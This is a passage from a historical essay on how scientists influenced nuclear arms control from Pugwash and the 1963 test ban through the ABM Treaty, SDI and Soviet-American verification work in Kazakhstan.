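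The manifesto used the Bikini test as evidence but did not call for an end to nuclear testing. Its one practical proposal was that scientists should meet. It is sometimes remembered as an appeal against testing, however, and *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes it that way.

### How Pugwash worked

Within days of the launch, Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, wrote to Russell offering to pay for a conference at Pugwash, his birthplace in Nova Scotia. The organisers did not take him seriously at first, because the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had offered to host them. They cancelled the Delhi meeting when the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising broke out in late 1956, then cabled Eaton to ask whether his offer still stood.

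Twenty-two scientists from ten countries attended the first Pugwash conference in July 1957. McMaster University counts seven Americans and three Soviets among them, while Kraft and Sachse count four Soviets. Rotblat and his colleagues had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants decided unanimously to hold more. Rotblat attributed this to the scientific habit of looking at a problem without prejudice, and to the participants, most of them physicists, already knowing one another's work.

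A committee of five, chaired by Russell, had to decide the purpose of further meetings. Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had sent a questionnaire to British and American scientists, and very few respondents wanted large public gatherings that passed resolutions. Leo Szilard pressed for small meetings aimed at influencing governments, while Rabinowitch preferred somewhat larger ones where scientists could clarify their own thinking. After two days of argument, the committee agreed to alternate between the two kinds.

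The committee chose whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. Participants represented only themselves. Journalists could not attend, and nobody could attribute a remark to the speaker. The organisers circulated papers in advance, as for an academic conference, and left plenty of time for picnics and walks on the beach, where people could talk even more freely. Organisers of talks between AI scientists from rival countries have since copied this format.

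Western members such as Rotblat and Rabinowitch could criticise their governments freely, but those governments were suspicious of them and did not have to listen. The Soviet participants belonged to their country's scientific and political elite, and some had direct links to the Kremlin. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength": a scientist in a dictatorship may find it easier to reach the people in power than one in a democracy.

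It is less clear how freely the Soviet members spoke. Rotblat remembered them saying what they thought, whether or not it was official policy. Kraft and Sachse stress that officials strictly controlled scientists from the communist countries, briefing them before each conference and questioning them afterwards. One incident suggests that some of them managed to serve both their government and Pugwash. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed this because joining an obvious propaganda exercise would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee refused. Afterwards Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for defeating the proposal.

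Western critics called the Pugwash participants Communists or dupes. Around 1960 the American and British governments began to find the meetings useful, and people close to power started to attend, including Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser. As Pugwash gained respectability, it changed from a public appeal to humanity into a private channel between experts. By the early 1960s its committee regarded its most famous campaigners, Russell, Szilard and Linus Pauling, as troublesome, and all three became less involved. The American group also stopped taking Eaton's money because he was openly friendly with Khrushchev.

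### Pauling, Teller and the baby teeth

Pauling campaigned publicly, launching a petition against nuclear testing in May 1957. Two thousand American scientists signed it within two weeks. It had 11,000 signatures within a few months, and he delivered it to the United Nations in January 1958.

Pauling's most alarming figures concerned carbon-14. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into this radioactive form of carbon. Living things absorb it along with ordinary carbon, so it reaches the cells that carry heredity. Bombs made "cleaner" by relying less on fission would still produce it, since fusion also releases plenty of neutrons. Half of the carbon-14 remains after 5,600 years. Pauling, and Andrei Sakharov in the Soviet Union, estimated that over its lifetime the carbon-14 from atmospheric tests would cause millions of cases of serious harm to health.

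Teller and Willard Libby, a chemist on the Atomic Energy Commission, disputed the importance of such figures. Libby thought fallout trivial compared with natural radiation and the other risks of ordinary life. Teller wrote in 1962 that fallout "was not worth worrying about".

By the early 1960s, according to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), the two camps in the fallout debate differed little in their scientific analysis and mainly disagreed about how to judge the consequences morally. If fallout caused a million cases of illness over ten thousand years, for example, that would average a hundred a year worldwide. Doctors could not distinguish these from other illness, and the risk to any one person would be minute, but a million people who had never agreed to the tests would still be harmed. Scientists could supply the estimate, but their expertise could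 not settle whether to judge it by the individual risk or the total harm.

It was also uncertain whether very small doses did any harm. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, collected 320,000 baby teeth from local families and had them tested for strontium-90. The tests found it at easily measurable levels, which showed that children were receiving doses but not whether those doses harmed them. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, reported in *Science* in 1961 that levels were higher in children born later in the 1950s. The survey also let families contribute to the research, which a petition signed by professors could not do.

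In 1960 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee summoned Pauling to a hearing led by Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, and asked him whether Communists had helped with his petition. Pauling refused to name the people who had collected signatures for him, and the subcommittee did not punish him. On 28 April 1962 he carried a placard against testing outside the White House, and the next evening he attended the Kennedys' dinner there for Nobel laureates. His Peace Prize came in October 1963, on the day the test ban took effect. Pauling was far less vulnerable to government pressure than the physicists who lost their clearances in the early 1950s, because his influence did not depend on a government post.

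### The experts in Geneva

Pauling could build public support for a test ban, but no American president would sign one unless the United States could detect Soviet cheating. Physicists and seismologists had to determine whether it could.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower brought outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Until then he had heard about testing mainly from Lewis Strauss's Atomic Energy Commission and from weapons scientists such as Teller. Hans Bethe sat on the new committee, which gave supporters of a test ban some of the insider access they had lost with Oppenheimer. In the spring of 1958 the committee advised Eisenhower that a ban would, on balance, benefit the United States.

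That summer, experts from East and West met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They agreed that about 180 monitoring posts worldwide could do it, if inspectors could also visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Eisenhower responded on 22 August by offering to negotiate a treaty and to suspend American tests for a year. By early November the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped testing.

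This is one of the clearest cases in nuclear history of scientists moving policy. Some people thought they had moved it too far. Kissinger, then at Harvard, complained in *Foreign Affairs* that the conference had forced a critical policy decision on the United States when only the technical side had been properly explored. He wanted to phase out tests that produced fallout and keep the rest, at least until there was a general disarmament agreement. The 1963 treaty came closer to his proposal than to what the experts had in mind.

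The experts' agreement soon broke down. Underground explosions shake the earth much as small earthquakes do, and those are common. In October 1958 the Americans set off a five-kiloton underground test called Logan, and concluded from the data that the Geneva network would perform worse than the experts had promised. Then physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force, pointed out that a country could cheat by exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, where the surrounding air would reduce the shock to the rock and weaken the seismic signal. By 1963 the Americans estimated that this reduced the signal by a factor of 200 or more. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, blamed the failure to get a treaty in 1960 on the American "big hole" obsession.

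American and Soviet scientists met again to review the new evidence, and this time they split along national lines. They disagreed about what the instruments could do, which theories were valid and how to interpret the data (Barth, 1998, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*). Their split is evidence against Rotblat's belief that scientists can look at a problem without prejudice, at least when their governments have a stake in the answer.

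The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In December, an American test in a New Mexico salt bed, called Gnome, gave a much stronger signal than predicted, and stations as far away as Sweden and Japan picked it up. Many people concluded that the worry about muffled tests was mistaken, although Gnome had not been muffled. A less publicized result was that American scientists, using the seismic signals alone, would have mistaken the explosion for an earthquake about 80 miles underground, when its true depth was 1,200 feet. Under the American proposals of the time, inspectors would have had no right to visit the actual site.

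### Seven inspections or three

By early 1963 the dispute had narrowed to how many on-site inspections the United States could make each year in the Soviet Union. The United States wanted seven, and Khrushchev offered two or three. He was angry because he believed that Wiesner and an American diplomat had told Soviet officials that about three would be enough. The Americans denied making such an offer, and the Soviet officials may have mistaken an informal remark for a concession.

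Very little science supported either number. American scientists working on inspection methods told Congress in March that the proposed system would have some chance of identifying a secret test, but they could not say how much. They had never tried their techniques in the field, and they admitted that a careful cheat could probably leave no proof. Supporters of the treaty replied that a cheat could not be sure of getting away with it, and that an unlimited arms race was the greater risk. Their argument was reasonable, but it supported three inspections about as well as seven. The dispute was really about trust, because the Soviet government suspected that inspectors would spy and many senators expected it to cheat.

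A compromise on five inspections might not have got a complete ban through the Senate. Senator Joseph Clark's staff counted at most 57 senators in favour of the American proposal, ten short of the two-thirds needed. Wiesner later wondered whether the Senate would have accepted a complete ban with any number of inspections. American seismologists did not get their instruments onto Soviet soil until the 1980s.

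### Why a treaty came in 1963

Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, so banning them required no inspectors. Brazil suggested in July 1962 that negotiators concentrate on these tests, and on 27 August the United States and Britain proposed a draft treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans. The Soviet Union rejected the draft but later agreed to a very similar treaty in Moscow. Negotiators initialled it on 25 July 1963, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

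The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helps to explain why the Soviet Union came to accept the terms, but not the terms themselves, which had already been proposed. The crisis had shown both leaders how close they could come to war and how hard it was to get a message through in time. In April 1963 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for a direct line between the two governments, and they formally agreed on the "hot line" in June.

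Kennedy and Khrushchev also had other reasons to agree to a test ban. Kennedy wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. According to Jacobson and Stein, he warned his negotiators before they left that they might not get another good opportunity to halt the spread of testing and fallout. Khrushchev's quarrel with China was getting worse, which gave him a reason to seek better relations with the West. Both countries had also just finished long series of atmospheric tests, so neither had to give up much by stopping then.

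The effect of mass protest is harder to judge. Both governments resumed atmospheric testing despite it. Kennedy was deeply troubled by fallout and thought more tests would bring only marginal military gains, yet ordered them in 1962 because he accepted the argument that the United States could not leave a second Soviet series unanswered. Mian and colleagues claim only that scientists gave technical support to the public's wish to end the tests, and that this "helped enable" the treaty, which seems about right.

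The best evidence that the scientists mattered comes from an opponent, Senator Dodd, who had led the questioning of Pauling. In February 1963 Dodd attacked the proposed complete test ban, but in May he introduced a resolution calling for an immediate ban on all tests "that contaminate the atmosphere or the oceans". Thirty-three other senators joined him. Dodd may partly have wanted to head off a complete ban, and Kennedy worried that the resolution would do so. But the harm Dodd named was the one that Pauling, Rotblat and the St Louis survey had spent years publicising, and by 1963 even a senator who distrusted both Pauling and the Soviet Union could want to stop it.

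The case that Pugwash helped bring about the treaty is weaker. McMaster University credits it with a crucial role, and Gronlund says that its meetings laid the groundwork. Kraft and Sachse are more cautious, pointing out that participants avoided writing down sensitive matters, so even a historian with full access to the archives would struggle to trace a decision in Moscow to a conversation at a conference. Pugwash probably did help experts on each side understand what worried the other. But the hardest technical problem, how to police underground tests, was still unsolved in 1963, and the governments reached agreement by leaving those tests out of the treaty.

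The go-between whose role that spring is clearest was Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, not a scientist. He visited Khrushchev at Kennedy's request to assure him that the president really wanted a treaty. On his return he urged Kennedy to give a speech about peace. Kennedy had already decided to give one, and Cousins helped settle the timing. In the speech, on 10 June, Kennedy announced the Moscow talks and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

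Kennedy and Khrushchev would probably have looked for some agreement after the Cuban missile crisis even if no scientist had campaigned against testing. But it is much less likely that their first major agreement would have been about fallout. Scientists had spent nine years making that danger familiar, and the two governments could remove it without trusting each other much.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed governments to remove the fallout without giving up the arms race. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. Both the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. France and China never signed, and they tested in the atmosphere until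 1974 and 1980 respectively.

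## Missile defence, verification and Soviet scientists, from 1964

The test ban left both governments free to go on building missiles. By the early 1960s they were also working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, in which radars track incoming warheads and guide interceptor missiles towards them. Many American physicists concluded that these systems would speed up the arms race, even though they were defensive.

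### The arithmetic of interceptors

Suppose a country faces 100 enemy warheads, and each of its interceptors has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fires two at every warhead, it needs 200 interceptors, and about four warheads get through. The attacker then adds nine decoys to each warhead. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal balloon flies alongside a real warhead, and radar may not be able to tell them apart. The defender now faces 1,000 objects and needs 2,000 interceptors. If a decoy costs $100,000 and an interceptor $10 million, the attacker has spent $90 million, and the defender must spend another $18 billion to restore its earlier protection. If it keeps only its 200 interceptors and fires one at each of 200 objects, about 84 warheads get through.

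These prices are invented, but the argument holds whenever a decoy costs much less than the interceptors it uses up. Time's *The ABM* (1969) mentioned metallic balloons, dummy warheads and masses of tiny metal strips, all within the reach of both superpowers. An attacker can also add real warheads, which cost far more than balloons but still give the attacker an advantage if each costs less than the two interceptors needed to stop it.

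The attacker also must decide how much to add without knowing how well the defence works, and cautious planners assume that it works well. American planners assumed this about Soviet defences. In November 1966 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, announced that the Soviet Union was deploying an ABM system around Moscow, and leaks from his department described a second, larger one. The United States was already developing missiles with several warheads each, to be sure of overwhelming any such defence. The larger system later turned out to be for shooting down aircraft, as Primack and von Hippel (1974) recount in *Advice and Dissent*.

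The argument is strongest for the defence of cities, where even a few warheads getting through would be a catastrophe. A country defending its missile silos needs to save only enough of them to retaliate. Hans Bethe, a leading critic of missile defence, accepted short-range interceptors to defend silos. Other advisers disagreed about the costs. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1966), which advises the Pentagon, suggested that if the budget forced a choice, an ABM system might buy "substantially more deterrence" than a further major upgrade of the offensive forces.

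### Johnson overrules his advisers

Eisenhower and Kennedy had both declined to deploy an ABM system after their science advisers told them that the technology was inadequate. Kennedy's advisers had changed his mind, since he had attacked Eisenhower over the issue in the 1960 campaign. In 1967 McNamara hoped that scientists could change President Johnson's mind too, and invited everyone who had served as presidential science adviser or as the Pentagon's director of research to meet him. All except John Foster, the research director at the time, told Johnson why they opposed deployment. According to Primack and von Hippel, Johnson "was not impressed".

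Johnson was under pressure from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, powerful senators and Richard Nixon, who threatened on 14 September to make missile defence an issue in the 1968 election. Four days later McNamara announced a "light" system called Sentinel, supposedly to protect the country against China, which did not yet have intercontinental missiles.

McNamara spent much of his speech arguing against missile defence. He warned of a "mad momentum" in the development of nuclear weapons and named seven scientists, including Foster, who had unanimously advised against a heavy system to stop a Soviet attack. He did not say that six of them had also opposed the light system he was announcing, and the public could not have known because they had given their advice in confidence. McNamara had used the six scientists' authority to support a decision they thought was wrong.

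### Scientists in the suburbs

Some of the advisers then took the argument to Congress and the public. Bethe and Richard Garwin published their article on decoys and blinded radars in *Scientific American* in March 1968. It reached members of Congress who had begun to worry about missile defence because the army wanted to put 13 of its 17 interceptor sites near major cities. The long-range interceptors would carry nuclear warheads about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and people living nearby feared that one might go off by accident.

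Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, learned that one of the sites would be close to them. Gronlund describes how they gave talks, briefed reporters and supplied local activists with fact sheets. When Pentagon officials came to explain the project, they met an angry audience that already knew the counter-arguments. Physicists did similar work in other cities.

In March 1969 President Nixon moved the interceptors away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard. Its main purpose was now to protect missile silos. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) publicly opposed the new plan within a week. The Senate Armed Services Committee had heard no opposing witnesses the year before, so the Foreign Relations Committee set up a subcommittee to hear some. Bethe, Herbert York and two former presidential science advisers testified against the system. Their objections were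 both technical and strategic, but the debate came to centre on the technical ones because opponents hoped these would persuade members of Congress whatever their politics.

Melvin Laird, the new Secretary of Defense, told the subcommittee that independent scientists supported him. Senator Fulbright asked who they were, and Laird later sent eight names. The subcommittee invited four. One declined because his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified", and the other three, including Edward Teller, did not try to answer the technical objections. They supported Safeguard as a first commitment to missile defence, and Teller hoped it would grow into a system to protect the whole population, which Nixon had said he did not want. Foster said an outside panel had reported that the equipment would do what the Pentagon wanted. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the panel, replied that the panel had made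 no such recommendation.

Scientists were far more united against missile defence than they had been over the hydrogen bomb. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on such matters opposed it. Even so, Vice President Agnew broke a tie in the Senate to approve money for the first two Safeguard sites. The administration could see that it might lose the next vote and, according to von Hippel, decided to trade the system away in negotiations with the Soviet Union.

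The physicists' influence is hard to separate from the residents'. Nixon's first response shows that the residents could have had the interceptors moved without any help from physicists. But the residents had little reason to keep objecting once the sites were in remote parts of the country, and half the Senate still voted no. The critics lost access to the president in 1973, when Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee, some of whose members had publicly opposed him on missile defence and on a supersonic airliner.

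### Adler's account of the 1972 treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. The treaty and a 1974 protocol limited each country to one site with 100 interceptors. The historian James Cameron notes that a companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side.

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler argues that the idea behind the treaty came from a network of like-minded American experts, which he calls an epistemic community. Between about 1958 and 1960, physicists, economists and strategists developed a theory that the purpose of arms control was stability. Neither side should be able to gain by striking first, so each should want the other's retaliatory missiles to be safe, and it might even be better to leave cities undefended. Many senior officers found this very odd. The idea still spread, and in 1961 an expanded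 edition of a journal issue on arms control sold out its printing of 20,000 copies.

Adler describes what followed as a kind of evolution, in which the experts produced the idea, the American government selected it as the basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union through talks and personal contacts. Some of the scientists would have preferred disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) attributes the group's success to a high level of agreement on concrete policy goals, which is compatible with this difference, since people can want the same treaty for different reasons. Moral authority had little to do with the group's success. The economists in the group wrote about nuclear war with such detachment that some critics found their writing repellent.

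Soviet scientists did not accept the case against missile defence at first. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, early in 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. That year American scientists also proposed a treaty to their Soviet colleagues. The argument continued in a smaller group organised by the Harvard chemist Paul Doty and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, with helping to persuade their government.

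The best direct evidence is a report that Millionshchikov drafted for the Academy shortly before he died in 1972, in which he credited the ABM Treaty and other agreements to these informal talks. He was well placed to know, but he was summing up fifteen years of Pugwash for the body that had sent him there, so he had good reason to make the work sound worthwhile.

Adler lists several other motives for the Soviet leaders. They thought the Americans were well ahead in technology, and they wanted to lock in equality with the United States, strengthen détente (the easing of Cold War tension) and spend the savings on the civilian economy. Cost mattered in Washington too, where Johnson had at first resisted a $20 billion system because he was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful treaties have generally served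 several purposes at once, and that the ABM Treaty's supporters could present it as a step towards disarmament, a source of stability or a way to gain an advantage.

A government that expects to lose a race in missile defence has reason to want a ban, whatever its physicists think. But Soviet leaders might easily have taken an American proposal to leave cities undefended for a trick. Soviet scientists had been discussing the idea with Americans for years before the negotiations, and could tell their leaders that the people proposing it were sincere. That was probably the most useful result of the scientists' talks.

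The treaty did not have all the effects its supporters hoped for. They had argued that defences would provoke a build-up of offensive missiles. The two countries gave up nearly all their defences but expanded their offensive forces anyway. They put more warheads on each missile, until each country had about 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles.

### Star Wars and the research boycott

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences, many of them in space, that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Critics called it Star Wars. In April 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter concluded in a report for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that the chance of protecting the population was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis for public expectations". In October, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) renewed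 the argument of 1968 in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* and predicted a major expansion of the arms race. Some of the possible countermeasures were very simple, such as spinning the missiles so that a laser had no time to burn through one spot, or polishing them to reflect the beam. Commentary (1984) reported that these criticisms, coming from such distinguished physicists, "seemed absolutely devastating".

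In 1985 the SDI office began offering research grants to universities. It said openly that it was "trying to sell something to Congress" and that a grant to somebody at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would help. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. By May 1986 the pledge had 6,500 signatures from academic scientists and engineers.

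The boycott could not stop the programme, because companies and government laboratories were still willing to take the money. But it made the scientists' criticism more credible. Scientists who criticise a government project often want funding for something else, and the programme's defenders could hardly say that of people who were turning grants down. The boycott also prevented the SDI office from presenting the universities as supporters.

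In 1987 the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, published a study of lasers and other directed-energy weapons. It estimated that scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research before anyone could make an informed decision about whether such weapons would be effective. Gronlund, who had co-written a status report on the boycott, says the study found SDI unworkable, but its conclusion was more cautious. The estimate still did a great deal of damage to a programme whose supporters had presented it as an answer to the threat of the 1980s.

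The United States had deployed none of SDI when President Clinton cancelled it in 1993. Gronlund gives much of the credit to the scientists, but the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, and the expense would have been hard to justify even if every physicist in the country had supported the programme.

### Nuclear winter

Another dispute of the 1980s was about the climate. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, reported in *Science* that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight after a nuclear war. Their simple model showed temperatures in continental interiors falling far below freezing for months, even in summer, but it left out the winds and oceans, which would moderate the cooling. Sagan had already described the results in a popular magazine that October. He argued that governments should cut their arsenals below the level that could set off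 such a "nuclear winter".

In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a more realistic model, which showed much milder cooling. They still expected serious harm but thought the most extreme outcomes were very unlikely. Sagan and his colleagues disagreed. Later work with better models has again suggested that even a limited war could severely damage harvests.

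Nobody could measure a nuclear winter as scientists had measured fallout. Predictions depended on how much would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how high the soot would rise, and scientists could reasonably disagree about all three. Sagan publicised an early result and attached a policy to it, which won attention for a real danger but also made it easy for opponents to dismiss the whole subject when the numbers changed.

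Soviet scientists ran their own studies, though their computers were poor. Von Hippel thinks the studies did more to spread concern internationally than to advance understanding. They also gave Senator Edward Kennedy a reason to invite Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and another vice president of the Soviet Academy, to testify in the United States.

### Velikhov's committee and Sakharov's exile

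Velikhov had built high-powered lasers and taken part in secret Soviet reviews that exposed the weaknesses of space-based defences. After Reagan's speech he set up the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, with Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet space research institute, as his deputy. Members of the Academy wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel chaired, was the only group to reply directly. It wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened, and Velikhov invited its leaders to Moscow.

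They hesitated because of Andrei Sakharov. In a private letter of July 1967, he had urged the Soviet leadership to accept the American proposal to limit missile defences, and he had asked permission to publish an article on the subject. The leadership ignored the letter and refused permission. In 1968 his essay on coexistence and intellectual freedom circulated in typescript and appeared abroad, and he lost his weapons work. He then campaigned for human rights and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the government banished him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners.

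The Federation had joined a partial boycott of scientific exchanges mainly because of the Soviet government's punishment of Sakharov, but it accepted Velikhov's invitation in November 1983. The choice was uncomfortable because the Soviet scientists who could reach their leaders were those who had stayed in favour with that government. A group that refused to meet them would have been less compromised, but would have had nobody useful to talk to.

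Velikhov's committee published a book in 1986 explaining how the Soviet Union could defeat space-based defences cheaply. The book relied on American publications and simple calculations, but no one had openly discussed such weapons in the Soviet Union before. Indignant citizens wrote to demand that the government prosecute the committee's members. Von Hippel judges that the committee's direct effect on the American debate was "negligible". In Moscow, the committee helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, not to build a Soviet version of SDI and to rely on countermeasures if the Americans built theirs. American supporters of SDI then found it harder to claim that the Soviets would build such a system first.

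Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986. At an international forum there in February 1987, Sakharov argued publicly that the Soviet Union should drop its condition that the United States give up SDI before any cuts in Soviet strategic missiles. He expected SDI to "collapse under its own weight". He was the only person at the forum whom nobody could suspect of saying what the government wanted. Later that month Gorbachev dropped the same condition for medium-range missiles, and the two countries signed a treaty eliminating them in December. It is not clear that Sakharov influenced this, since Gorbachev's advisers were telling him much the same thing.

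### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan was not interested. His administration's main public objection to a test ban was that nobody could be sure of detecting small Soviet tests, the same objection that had defeated the negotiators in 1963.

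In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran describe their work with Velikhov. At a Copenhagen conference in autumn 1985 marking the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth, Velikhov proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. Von Hippel offered to look for Western groups that would help.

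Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had a similar plan. The Soviet foreign ministry turned it down, so he took it to the Academy of Sciences. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, he proposed that his organisation and the Academy jointly run seismic stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and the American one in Nevada. Velikhov consulted his colleagues and got government approval over a weekend, then signed the agreement.

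American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. They chose instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, because explosions stand out more clearly at those frequencies. In 1979 a Norwegian station had recorded a distant earthquake and a Soviet test of only half a kiloton at almost the same time. The earthquake dominated the record at low frequencies, but the explosion showed up as a sharp spike in a higher band. The team set up three stations and put the permanent seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep to escape surface noise. They also set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

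The science was useful, but the political effect came from the presence of Americans with instruments beside a Soviet test site, because Soviet governments had treated on-site inspectors as spies since 1946. Colonel Ed Nawrocki, who worked for Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, later admitted how awkward this was for him and other opponents of a test ban. He explained that Perle's office had relied on verification as a "showstopper" and had given few other reasons for opposing a ban. If a ban was verifiable, its opponents would have to say publicly that they wanted to keep developing new weapons.

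In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate was much slower, and a moratorium became law only in October 1992. The law also required the government to negotiate a complete ban, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996.

Gronlund also credits von Hippel, Velikhov, Sagdeev and especially Cochran with rescuing an older treaty, signed in 1974, that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The two governments had disagreed for years about how to measure an explosion. In 1988, at the scientists' suggestion, each let the other's experts measure one of its tests using both sides' methods. Both governments ratified the treaty in 1990.

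### Radars, warheads and reactor fuel

Velikhov arranged several more visits. In 1987 he took members of Congress to a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States said violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors found that it was meant for early warning and unsuited to directing interceptors, but the treaty still did not allow it in that location. Two years later the Soviet government admitted the violation and began to tear down the radar. In 1989 American visitors went to a laser site that the Pentagon had described as part of a secret Soviet SDI. The lasers there were so weak that the operators had failed to detect a reflection from a satellite fitted with a special mirror.

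On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy let the scientists test radiation detectors on a cruiser, the *Slava*. American negotiators had refused to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships, arguing that inspectors could not tell them from conventional ones without intruding. A Soviet team flew a neutron detector past the ship on a helicopter and detected a warhead from 70 metres away. Cochran's group measured the warhead's gamma rays through the launcher. The test was fairly easy because the launcher stood unshielded on deck. The US Navy continued to oppose inspections of its ships.

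Other ideas were published but never adopted. Von Hippel and colleagues recount that researchers worked out how to verify the destruction of warheads, and how to estimate a country's past plutonium production from traces in the graphite of its reactors. The graphite method worked when an American laboratory tested it, but no treaty has used it.

The most valuable idea was a commercial one, which Thomas Neff, a physicist who had written a book on the uranium market, raised at a workshop in Washington in October 1991. He suggested to a Soviet official that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The resulting deal disposed of 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads. It supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations from 1993 to 2013 and earned Russia roughly $17 billion. Neff did not need moral authority,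 because he was offering a government short of money a buyer for something it wanted to get rid of.

### One weekend and six years

Velikhov got approval for the seismic stations in a weekend, while American supporters of a test moratorium needed six years to get one through the Senate. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista attributes such differences to the structure of the two states. In the Soviet Union hardly anyone could reach the people who made decisions, but anyone who did could change policy quickly, because no legislature or independent press stood in the way. In the United States scientists had many more openings, through Congress, the newspapers and the courts, but their opponents had just as many.

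The concentration of power helped Soviet scientists only when the leader was willing to listen. Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, on a trip to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. Sakharov, who had far more standing as a weapons designer, had made his case to the same political system in 1967 without success. Until 1985, the scientists' main achievement was having arguments and foreign contacts ready in case a leader would listen.

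The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships, which seems to contradict Evangelista. The argument is plainly right about mass protest. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to call for a nuclear freeze, and nothing like that could have happened in Moscow. But Evangelista is describing private advice, and a government can suppress demonstrations while still listening to its physicists.

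The three participants are describing their own work, and they say only that they and many others helped with the arms cuts that Gorbachev made possible, which seems fair. The seismic stations would not have existed without Gorbachev, but he might have struggled to convince Congress that he would accept inspection if nobody had offered him such a quick way to show it.

### How long the agreements lasted

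Soviet policy had changed quickly but could be reversed, and American policy proved no more permanent. Clinton replaced SDI with a smaller programme of ground-based interceptors. In April 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists published a report on the countermeasures an attacker could use to get past them, and that September Clinton cited countermeasures among his reasons for not deploying the system. His successor, George W. Bush, wanted to deploy it, and in 2002 he withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty. Rathjens and Kaysen, two veterans of the earlier debates, compared his decision to Johnson's in 1967 and thought both had more to do with elections than with any prospect of protecting the population. The physicists' case had hardly changed in 35 years, but the Soviet Union was gone and the physicists no longer had a large public movement behind them.

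The United States left the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. The complete test ban has never come into force because it still needs ratification by nine countries, including the United States. Even so, no country except North Korea has carried out a confirmed nuclear test since 1998.

New START, a 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was the last major arms control agreement between the two countries. They extended it unconditionally for five years in 2021, although critics wanted Russian concessions in return (CSBA, *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*). It expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

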